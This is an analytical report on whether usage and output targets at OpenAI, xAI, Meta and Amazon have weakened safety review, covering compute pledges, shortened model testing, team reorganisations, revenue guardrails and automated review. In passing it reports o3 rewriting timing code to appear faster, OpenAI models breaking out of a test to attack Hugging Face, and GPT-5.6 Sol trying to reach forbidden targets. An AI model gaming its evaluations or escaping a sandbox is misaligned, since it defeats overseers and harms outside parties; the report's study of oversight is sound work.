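The claim that a target cut a safety budget at OpenAI is an inference from separate reports about computing power, testing time and teams. The oldest report concerns a pledge from July 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, after both of the team's leaders had resigned and about 25 members remained, OpenAI dissolved it.

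Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the team never received anything close to the promised share (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got a much smaller amount in the company's quarterly budgets. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, as any research team could, executives routinely refused. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

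The sources spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, departing employees had to sign agreements that allowed OpenAI to take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he would change the terms. Such agreements probably kept some critics silent. They also make it harder to judge how widely colleagues shared the complaint.

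The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. According to one source, the team never learned whether it would get equal amounts each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If most of it was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could not yet have broken its promise in May 2024, but by then the team no longer existed.

Even on a generous reading, the safety team's share of computing power would shrink as OpenAI's volume rose, because the 20% referred to what the company had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, and the team got 5 units in each of the four years. If the company's total rose to 400 units, those 5 would be little more than 1% of it, even though OpenAI had delivered the full amount.

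It is less clear whether the chips went to serving a growing number of users. Kahn and colleagues report that by December 2024 the company was complaining that it could barely find enough computing power to meet demand for ChatGPT. But Kahn's sources also described a political cause. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had been the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. In November 2023 he voted to fire Altman, who soon returned to his post. Five sources said the team's difficulties grew worse after that, while one said they had existed from the beginning.

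Superalignment also did research on future systems, and a company could underfund such research while spending more on reviewing its current products. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Leike in their reply that they planned to put much more emphasis on testing the models then in development.

### Days instead of months

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The newspaper spoke to eight people who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). One current tester called the change reckless and said the company should have been growing more cautious. The report also described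 less thorough testing and fewer resources for reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to automated tools and to tests on nearly finished models. Automation is a serious answer, because OpenAI may have spent much of its six months on GPT-4 inventing tests that it could later rerun in hours. If so, the time needed for a good review fell along with the time allowed. A fair comparison would require knowing the number and kind of tests each model went through and the faults they found, which neither side has published.

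The argument about nearly finished models relies on the assumption that the last changes before release matter little, and it looks weaker after OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o. The update came out two weeks after the Financial Times report. Several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to make the model sycophantic, and the company concluded that there was no such thing as a small launch.

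The recorded length of outside tests varies. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, got an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before its release in February 2025. For o3, released that April, METR had three weeks, according to The Decoder, so "days" was not true of every tester and every model. In that time, METR found that o3 cheated on about 1% to 2% of test tasks, for example by rewriting the code that timed its work so that it appeared much faster than it was. But METR considered the period relatively short. Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR's warning that it had tested o3 only with simple supporting software and that more effort would probably have brought out higher performance. This is a problem if the test is meant to find the limit of what a model can do.

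All the accounts attribute the shortened tests to competition from companies such as Google, Meta and China's DeepSeek. A company in that position may well also set targets for users or launches, but none of the eight people is reported to have mentioned one. The first link, from a target to fewer resources, remains a plausible guess in this case.

By July 2026 outside testers were complaining about limited access to models as well as short testing time. Several told Axios that they often had to share a single connection to a model with other testers, and that the developer limited the number of requests over that connection. They soon reached the limit and could not run large tests before the release date. If the limit were 10,000 requests a day and five groups shared the connection equally, each group could make 10,000 requests in five days. A group whose test needed 30,000 requests could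 not finish it in that time, even if it hired more people.

Cost has become another obstacle to testing. The best way to find out whether a model can break into well-defended software is to test it on unpublished flaws, since it may have seen the published ones in training. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would have to outbid the Russian and North Korean governments. A cheaper substitute is to use flaws that have only recently become public. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI built for a later model from 20 serious flaws of this kind. Outside testers could copy that approach, but they would have to keep replacing the flaws as they entered the training data of new models.

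Testers also have little power to demand better terms, because developers give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on a company's good side, which he said leads to short testing windows and limited access. The testers did not say which companies treated them worst. OpenAI says it gives outside groups early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several groups, direct access to the model's reasoning. This access allows deeper testing but does not extend the time available for it.

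### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to the summary of the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), existing teams took over the work, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before its planned stock market listing. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

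OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrects an earlier version that repeated the Financial Times's account. Engadget apologised for the inaccuracy and now understands that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer heads the team. Constantin added OpenAI's denial to her article and admitted that her outlet should have asked for comment first. She noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

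Both sides say that specialists are responsible for separate risks. They disagree mainly over whether those specialists still make up one team. According to Constantin, nobody appears to have lost a job. Neither side has said how many people worked on preparedness before and after July, or how much computing power they had, so their accounts don't show whether review capacity fell.

The reorganisation could still affect safety review. CTech reported that Brockman defended it as "deeper integration" of safety with research and model development. Specialists who work alongside a model's developers may hear about a danger sooner, but they may also find it harder to object to a launch that everyone around them wants. Without a single head of preparedness, they also have one fewer senior person to argue for chips and staff. Jain's position above all of them would reduce that risk if she has enough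 influence.

Critics see a pattern in the teams OpenAI has dissolved. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists three other groups dissolved since 2024: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. It also reports that Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that can improve itself. Heidecke and the company's head of ethics had left in the preceding weeks, but these departures are poor evidence that OpenAI had singled out safety for cuts, because senior people on the commercial side were leaving too. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) mentions that the chief revenue officer was leaving after less than a year and that the former chief operating officer had recently gone.

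### The pause of August 2026

In the same weeks, OpenAI gave up time and computing power for the sake of safety on a scale it had not made public before. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, first published in December 2023. A model counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

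OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late and important stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns, and that the framework had committed the company to pausing at the Critical level.

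The written threshold may not have been the only cause. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack on Hugging Face specifically. But in its own statement it named the attack as one of two developments behind the slowdown, and it later said the two-week pause came after the incident and was meant to harden its training systems. If the attack was decisive, the promise alone might not have been enough, and harm did lead managers to devote more resources to review, contrary to the fourth link.

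The company used the time partly to extend its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which a model could use tools. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity rather than let it continue, the opposite of what happens when a patent examiner runs out of time.

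OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. The 2023 pledge was also 20%, by coincidence, but it was a share of a fixed stock of chips, while the computing power needed for monitoring rises with the amount of activity monitored. If that activity doubles, the computing power for checking it doubles too, so automated monitoring still covers the same share of activity, but the number of people who respond to alerts does not automatically increase.

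OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that the model was Critical and said it planned a release with limits on the most advanced cyber abilities. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with the usual cyber safeguards off, Astra never tried to reach forbidden targets, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried 56% of the time. The pause can explain only part of the improvement, because OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects.

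The pause is the strongest evidence that OpenAI does not always put growth first. The company lost research time while it was preparing for a stock market listing and competing hard with Anthropic. But ChatGPT stayed available while training was paused, so OpenAI did not have to sacrifice any goal for daily users. The threshold behind the pause also measures what a model can do, so user growth alone would not meet it, even if that growth far exceeded what reviewers could handle.

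## xAI and Meta: a usage metric, a cost limit and automated risk review

Most reports on OpenAI cover either its usage goals or its safety staffing. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a single Washington Post investigation covers both. Leaked documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describe two other arrangements, in which the number of safety reviewers matters less than what they may do and which cases they see. One limited how much revenue a safety team could cost the company. In the other, software approves most of the product changes that people used to approve.

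### User active seconds at xAI

Musk left his post in the US government in May 2025 and began pressing xAI's staff to make Grok, the company's chatbot, more popular. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, citing two unnamed people, reported in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that he promoted a new metric at one meeting after another. The metric, "user active seconds", measures how long people spend talking to Grok. The reporters mention no figure that staff had to reach, so it was an engagement metric and not a volume target.

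Unlike a count of daily users, the metric is higher when a chatbot keeps someone in conversation for another hour and lower when it answers a question quickly so that the user can leave. Grok's "companions", characters that users can talk to, suited the metric well. The Post obtained the instructions for one of them, Ani, which described her as possessive, extremely jealous and expecting the user's undivided adoration. Another companion's instructions were to ask a fun question if the conversation stalled. It is unclear from the instructions whether anyone wrote them to raise the metric.

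xAI also loosened its rules on sexual content. It had originally advised staff on several teams to skip such material when they labelled data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two people said this had changed by summer 2025. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three employees, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams, according to two unnamed sources. Neither Musk nor xAI responded to the Post's detailed questions. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size is a poor guide to how many people checked the image tools. Much of the remaining responsibility lay with a few senior leaders in charge of product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced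 their departures in early December.

Safety staff at X, the social network that Musk also owns, repeatedly warned management that xAI's tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, but they had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. X's filters were also poorly suited to the problem, because they caught child abuse material largely by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones, and a newly edited photograph would not match any of them.

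### Eleven days of images

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group used AI to help classify a sample of 20,000 images. It classed 12,995 as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images that probably showed children, and scaled these shares up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the estimate for children between about 19,000 and 28,000. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that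 the group did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so nobody knows how many of the 3 million showed real people who had not consented. The New York Times (2026) counted only sexualised images of women and made a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of a separate sample of more than 20,000 images.

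No safety team could have checked this output by hand, since at ten seconds an image, reviewing 4.6 million images would have taken about 145 people working eight hours a day for all 11 days. Deciding before launch to block sexualised edits of real people's photographs would have taken far less work, and X's staff had already given management the reason to do so. A larger safety team would have helped mainly if it had the authority to hold back the feature or time to build better filters.

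X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical blocks on 14 January. By comparison, OpenAI had begun withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. After X announced its restrictions, the Post found that users in the United States could still make revealing images of real people in the separate Grok app.

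Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December, according to figures from the analysis firm Sensor Tower cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. Grok rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's ranking of free apps to the top ten. Some of the growth may have come from the new model that Musk was advertising at the time, and some from curiosity about the scandal. Either way, downloads rose along with the harm, so a manager who followed downloads would have seen no reason in the figures to slow down.

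Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union put pressure on xAI to change by opening investigations. xAI then advertised new safety jobs, including one for an engineer to build software that detects abusive content. It also posted a job in Texas titled *Manager, Safety Operations*. Harm therefore prompted the company to seek more review capacity, although the advertisements do not show that anyone started work.

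### "Everyone's job is safety"

Several senior people left xAI in February 2026, including Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who had led research and safety (Nolan, 2026, *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*). One former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work. When critics accused him of dismantling the safety department, he replied that "everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, 2026, *Everyone's job is safety*).

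This arrangement has some merit, because the engineers who build a feature know it better than anyone and may stop thinking about safety if a separate department handles it. But when engineers have to lengthen conversations and also keep them safe, and the company measures only the length, safety is the kind of unmeasured duty that Holmstrom and Milgrom expect to suffer. X's safety staff also needed a specific person at xAI to warn, and they struggled to find one.

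This evidence doesn't show that the usage metric kept the safety team small. The former employee said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. If that is right, he might have employed as few safety staff without the metric. xAI was also only two years old and trying to catch up with larger rivals. The metric and the small team may both have resulted from the same priorities.

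### A limit on what reviewers may cost

Meta set its revenue guardrail as a written figure, which is unusual. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described it in November 2025 in an article that The Pulitzer Prizes republished. According to a February 2025 Meta document, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of that year. Meta's revenue for those six months was about $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. The manager in charge urged caution and reminded staff that the limit covered revenue lost from honest advertisements blocked by mistake as well as from scams.

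Suppose ten reviewers together block advertisements worth $1 million a day in revenue to Meta. They reach the limit after 135 days and have to stop about six weeks before the half-year ends. If the company hires ten more, the team reaches the limit after 68 days and has to stop for nearly four months. The larger team blocks the same amount as the smaller one, but a coverage ratio calculated from reviewers' hours would double.

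Another Meta document estimated that scam advertisements with a "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5 billion every six months, and the $135 million limit was less than 4% of that. The limit was somewhat looser than this comparison suggests, because Meta sells advertising space by auction and can sell a blocked advertiser's space to somebody else. If the replacements paid 80% of the original price, the team could remove $675 million worth of scam advertisements before reaching the limit.

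Under a second rule, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If the software rated 1,000 advertisers as 80% likely to be fraudulent, and the ratings were accurate, about 800 would be scammers, but Meta would ban none of them. This rule makes sense for a company that considers banning one honest advertiser as bad as leaving 19 scammers in place. Some caution is reasonable, because a wrongful ban can badly hurt a small business that depends on Facebook for customers. Fear of banning honest businesses explains less well why some of Meta's biggest customers could collect more than 500 violations without losing their accounts.

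The two rules work together. Extra reviewers help with the 95% rule, because they can find the evidence that raises an advertiser's rating from 80% to 97%, which allows Meta to ban it. But each ban uses up part of the 0.15% limit. The limit also gives the team a reason to keep the threshold high. If the team banned everyone rated at 80%, about a fifth of those removed would be honest, and the revenue lost from them would count against the limit without stopping any fraud.

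Meta made suspected scammers below the threshold pay more to win an auction, a "penalty bid" that was meant to make fraud less profitable. Meta also loses less revenue this way than through a ban, because it sells fewer scam advertisements but earns more from each. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall advertising revenue.

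Stone also said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Other figures in the documents give this some support. Executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut equals 2.8% of revenue, almost 19 times the supposed limit. Meta is unlikely to have planned it under a strict limit unless it expected other advertisers to replace most of the lost revenue, or other teams to make most of the cut. However, the manager's phrase "We have specific revenue guardrails" would be an unusual way to describe a forecast. A team that believes it has a limit will probably act as if it does, even if the finance department meant the figure only as a projection.

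Meta also replied that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. That could mean there were fewer scams, but people also stop reporting when their reports lead to no action. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the roughly 100,000 valid reports it received each week about fraudsters' messages.

### The China team

Meta also set up a special team to reduce banned advertising from China. Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham reported from Meta's records that scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content accounted for about 19% of the company's advertising revenue from China. The team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. After what a document called an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause, then disbanded it within months of its creation. By mid-2025 the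 share had risen to about 16%.

The fall and rebound suggest that the team's work made a difference, but the loss of staff can't account for the whole rebound, because Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies and shelved further measures that had worked in tests. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Stone also said the teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic*). A company could sensibly move staff to wherever they can prevent the most harm. But Meta's revenue from China was $18.4 billion in 2024, so ten percentage points of it were worth about $1.8 billion a year, and staff who wanted to penalise large Chinese partners in 2025 were told that "the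 revenue impact is too high".

Elsewhere in the same system, when software flagged an advertisement from one of Meta's main Chinese agencies, the advertisement stayed up until a person had looked at it. If staff were busy, that could take days or never happen, so a shortage of reviewers directly allowed flagged advertisements to keep running. Patent examiners who run out of time similarly tend to grant the patent.

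According to the documents, Meta was spending so heavily on virtual reality and AI in 2023 that it ordered safety staff to restrict their use of computing power and merely "keep the lights on". It had already laid off the whole team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. This is better evidence of competition for resources than anything reported about xAI, although safety review was competing with investment in new products, not with a volume target. Stone said that Meta had since greatly expanded the staff who deal with scam advertising.

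Whether Meta acted to reduce harm seems to have depended on how much the harm would cost the company. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, far less than the $3.5 billion that the riskiest ones brought in every six months. But Taiwan threatened a fine of about $180,000 for each scam advertisement from an advertiser whose identity Meta had not checked. Meta's staff calculated that these fines would exceed all its profits there, and the company hurried to verify every advertiser. Taiwan's government says investment scams in advertisements then fell by 96%, though it credits other measures too. Meta showed the advertisements blocked in Taiwan more often to people in other countries, so some of the harm moved there.

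### The guardrail in court

Several plaintiffs have since sued Meta over scam advertising. The US Virgin Islands filed its suit in December 2025, according to Storyboard18's *U.S. Virgin islands sues Meta over alleged scam profits*. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sued in April 2026, and Santa Clara County, California, sued in May. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scams, as Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads* reported.

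Two of the complaints go further than Horwitz did. CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California* reports that the county and the Consumer Federation allege that Meta's guardrails automatically slowed its work against scams if that work was likely to cost too much revenue. An automatic slowdown would be hard to reconcile with Stone's description of a projection. However, the lawsuits are not independent confirmation, because the Consumer Federation's case relies largely on Horwitz's reporting (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*) and the other plaintiffs cite the same investigation. Meta denies the allegations and says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in a year. A trial could establish how the limit worked if the court obtained the complete documents and heard from the manager who wrote about guardrails.

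### Instant decisions on product launches

Until 2025, people at Meta carried out almost all reviews of whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content, and a feature could not go out to billions of users until they approved it. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews.

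Under the new procedure, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the project's risks and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met them. People no longer review projects by default. They still review some, such as those that involve new risks, but the product team decides which ones.

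Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. But according to the documents, Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to call low-risk. Allyn and Bond report that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told them that Meta does not evaluate these teams mainly on privacy, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. If that happened again, the reviews would be nominal, and no one could tell them apart from real reviews by looking at the company's records.

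The argument for automation is that it frees experts for hard cases, and the effect could be large. If Meta carried out 30,000 reviews a year with 100 reviewers working 1,500 hours each, they could spend five hours on each review. If software took over 90% of the cases, they would have 50 hours for each of the remaining 3,000, or 25 hours if Meta then dismissed half the reviewers. Staff cuts alone therefore don't prove that hard cases get less attention.

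This works only if the hard cases reach the experts. If the questionnaire missed a serious risk in one in 50 of the 27,000 automated reviews, no expert would see 540 such cases a year. The people who fill in the questionnaire want to launch the product, and their answers will omit any risk they haven't thought of. Audits could reveal how often this happens if the auditors investigate the product rather than just reread the form.

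Meta cut staff as it automated risk review. In October 2025 Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer, told employees in the risk division that with a more automated process "we don't need as many roles in some areas", according to Molla's *Meta says it's replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs*. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the number of layoffs at more than 100. Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech* reports that the company still argued that handling routine decisions with technology let its teams focus on the most complex ones. Meta therefore used part of the time it saved to cut costs rather than to deepen review.

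*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) later described a gentler system than the leaked documents had. Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, Protti writes, and experts used to spend hours gathering information before each one. AI now fills in much of the paperwork and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code, when fixes are easier. In most cases it makes a first pass, and experts check its accuracy. If a person checks most decisions, the system assists reviewers more than it replaces them. But Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", and he gives no figures for how many risks the system misses.

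### What happened after the automation

No published record compares the harm from launches that software approved with the harm from launches that people approved, but an internal measure of incidents across Meta provides some evidence. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that the company planned a much wider reorganisation around AI agents in early 2026, and that in May it laid off 10% of its employees but called off a second wave of cuts. Világgazdaság's *Becsődölt a nagy Zuckerberg-terv* (2026), drawing on the same investigation, reports that code changes made with AI had risen by 220% in a year, new or improved features that reached users by 36%, and major technical and security incidents by 40%.

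Incidents per feature thus rose by only about 3%, which does not suggest that each launch had become much more dangerous. Users still faced 40% more major incidents in total. Many were probably technical failures that a privacy or child safety reviewer would not have been asked to prevent.

Meta is also replacing human review with automated review in its moderation of posts, and it has published more about this. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta moved roughly half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025 and planned to exceed 90% for some kinds of content. Meta says that in its tests these models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more real violations. If those results hold in practice, automation has made review better as well as cheaper.

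However, an average can hide a decline for some users. Suppose four-fifths of posts are in English and human reviewers make errors in 10% of cases in every language. If AI lowers the error rate to 7% for English posts but raises it to 15.5% for the rest, the overall rate falls 13%, to 8.7%. Meta employees describe a problem of this sort in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They say that the AI misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that some teams are half their former size. Meta could answer them by publishing error rates for each language.

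Mistakes also seem to have become harder to correct. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The group could document a response to only 98 of 296 appeals. These figures cover only the cases that one group collected, and a better-known group will collect more, so they don't measure how often the AI is wrong. In June Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation, recommended clearer explanations for disabled accounts and human review of difficult appeals.

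Regulators have some influence over launch reviews too. Since 2012, an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review products for privacy. Allyn and Bond report that Meta's Irish headquarters was to keep making decisions about products and user data in the European Union, which has stricter rules for online platforms. If European staff keep reviewing features that software approves elsewhere, Meta could compare the two sets of decisions to find risks the software misses.

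### What more reviewers would change

Doubling the number of safety reviewers would have different effects in the three arrangements. At xAI, the team of two or three would still have been small, but each new person would have added capacity where there was little. The new staff could have built filters for edited photographs, for instance. They would still have needed managers who acted on warnings, and X's safety staff did not have such managers.

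If Meta's guardrail was as firm as the February document implies, extra reviewers would have used up the allowance for lost revenue sooner. They could have chosen their cases better, removing the scams that did the most damage per dollar of lost revenue, but they would have needed a higher limit to block much more fraud. A company under such a limit can therefore truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety staff while removing almost the same amount of fraud.

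When risk review is automated, extra experts would improve only the decisions that reach them. Meta would get more from them if they audited a random sample of the software's approvals, or if the product team no longer decided when to involve a person.

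## Operating records from organisations with targets for AI use: code review and defence testing

When an engineer proposes a change to a program, software companies automatically log who submitted it, how long it waited, who approved it and whether anyone commented. Most reviewers look for ordinary faults, but they also catch security holes and errors that could take down a service, so code review is partly safety review. Since 2025, several large companies have set targets for how much their engineers use AI. Their logs can show what happens to reviewers after executives raise a target, which the patent and drug research could not.

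### Targets for engineers

Business Insider obtained documents that revealed Meta's targets, and Republic World's *After 700 Layoffs at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg Now Sets Bizarre Targets* and The Week (2026) summarised the documents. Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business* reports that Amazon employees described their company's target to the Financial Times.

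| Who had the target | Target | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, core product teams | AI assists 55% of code changes; 80% of mid-level to senior engineers use AI tools | Late 2025 |
| Meta, Scalable Machine Learning | AI assists 50% to 80% of coding | February 2026 |
| Meta, Creation | 65% of engineers write more than 75% of their code with AI | Mid-2026 |
| Amazon, developers | 80% use AI for coding at least once a week | Not reported |

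Meta said it was not tracking the Scalable Machine Learning goal with metrics.

Staff can meet these targets without creating extra work for reviewers. A developer at Amazon who asks an AI tool one coding question a week counts towards the 80%, and Meta's Creation engineers could reach their goal by using AI to write the same amount of code they used to write by hand. But Vishal Shah, the executive in charge of Meta's metaverse products, told staff to use AI to "go 5x faster", according to a message obtained by 404 Media. If programmers managed that, their reviewers would face about five times as many changes.

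Employees may also do more than a target requires if they think their careers depend on it. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reports that Meta and Uber track engineers' use of tokens (the units of text that AI models process) in performance reviews. At Amazon, some employees reportedly ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank, which the company dropped in May 2026 after concerns about computing costs. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports that the head of Shopify had called AI use "a baseline expectation" for staff. In September 2026 he complained about "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that make more work for the colleagues who have to review them.

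### Review after a "2x" mandate

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company before and after it gave its engineers a "2x" mandate, and reports that the volume of proposed changes outgrew the capacity to review them. Silent approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a change without commenting, roughly doubled and absorbed most of the extra volume. Changes written with AI took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to acceptance, and 22% longer overall.

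A silent approval looks the same in the logs whether the review was nominal or the reviewer read the change carefully and found nothing wrong. AI-written code was no less likely than other code to get a human review and went through about as many rounds of revision, so reviewers did not simply give up on it.

Late in the period, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, which let it keep up by bypassing its human reviewers. Many changes then spent less time waiting for a person, but the queue for substantive review never moved as fast as it had before.

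This is the most direct evidence so far for the first link, between targets and review resources. Management asked for more output, and review capacity did not grow to match. But the evidence comes from one company, and longer waits and approvals without comment don't show that more faults reached customers.

Faros AI has data on engineers at many more companies, though it sells software for tracking engineering work and benefits when managers worry about AI's effect on their teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites its 2025 figures, which cover more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more changes into the shared code. Their average change was 154% larger and took 91% longer to review, and the teams had 9% more bugs.

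There were nearly twice as many changes, and each was about two and a half times as large, so reviewers had about five times as much code to review. The number of finished tasks rose by a fifth. If the 91% refers to reviewers' working time, they spent about a quarter less time on each line. If it includes time in the queue, they may have spent even less.

Total bugs rose by 9%, but bugs per merged change fell by about 45%, so the data could be used to argue that code got worse or better. The lower rate may not mean better code, because the count includes only bugs that someone found, and teams that check less carefully may find fewer. Teams that take up AI eagerly may also have differed from the others beforehand.

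Targets are only one reason for reviewers' extra work. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. About a quarter described low-effort, AI-generated submissions from newcomers as a major problem. Newcomers often don't work for a company that has set them a target. Cheap AI tools would therefore probably have given reviewers more work even if no executive had set a target, so a before-and-after comparison at one company may overstate the target's effect.

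### Amazon's outages and approval rules

In December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Amazon blamed a wrongly configured access role and said the same problem could have occurred with any tool or a manual change. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, and said no customer had asked about it. The company still made peer review mandatory for access to live production systems.

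In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, including one in which customers could not check out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a briefing document for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

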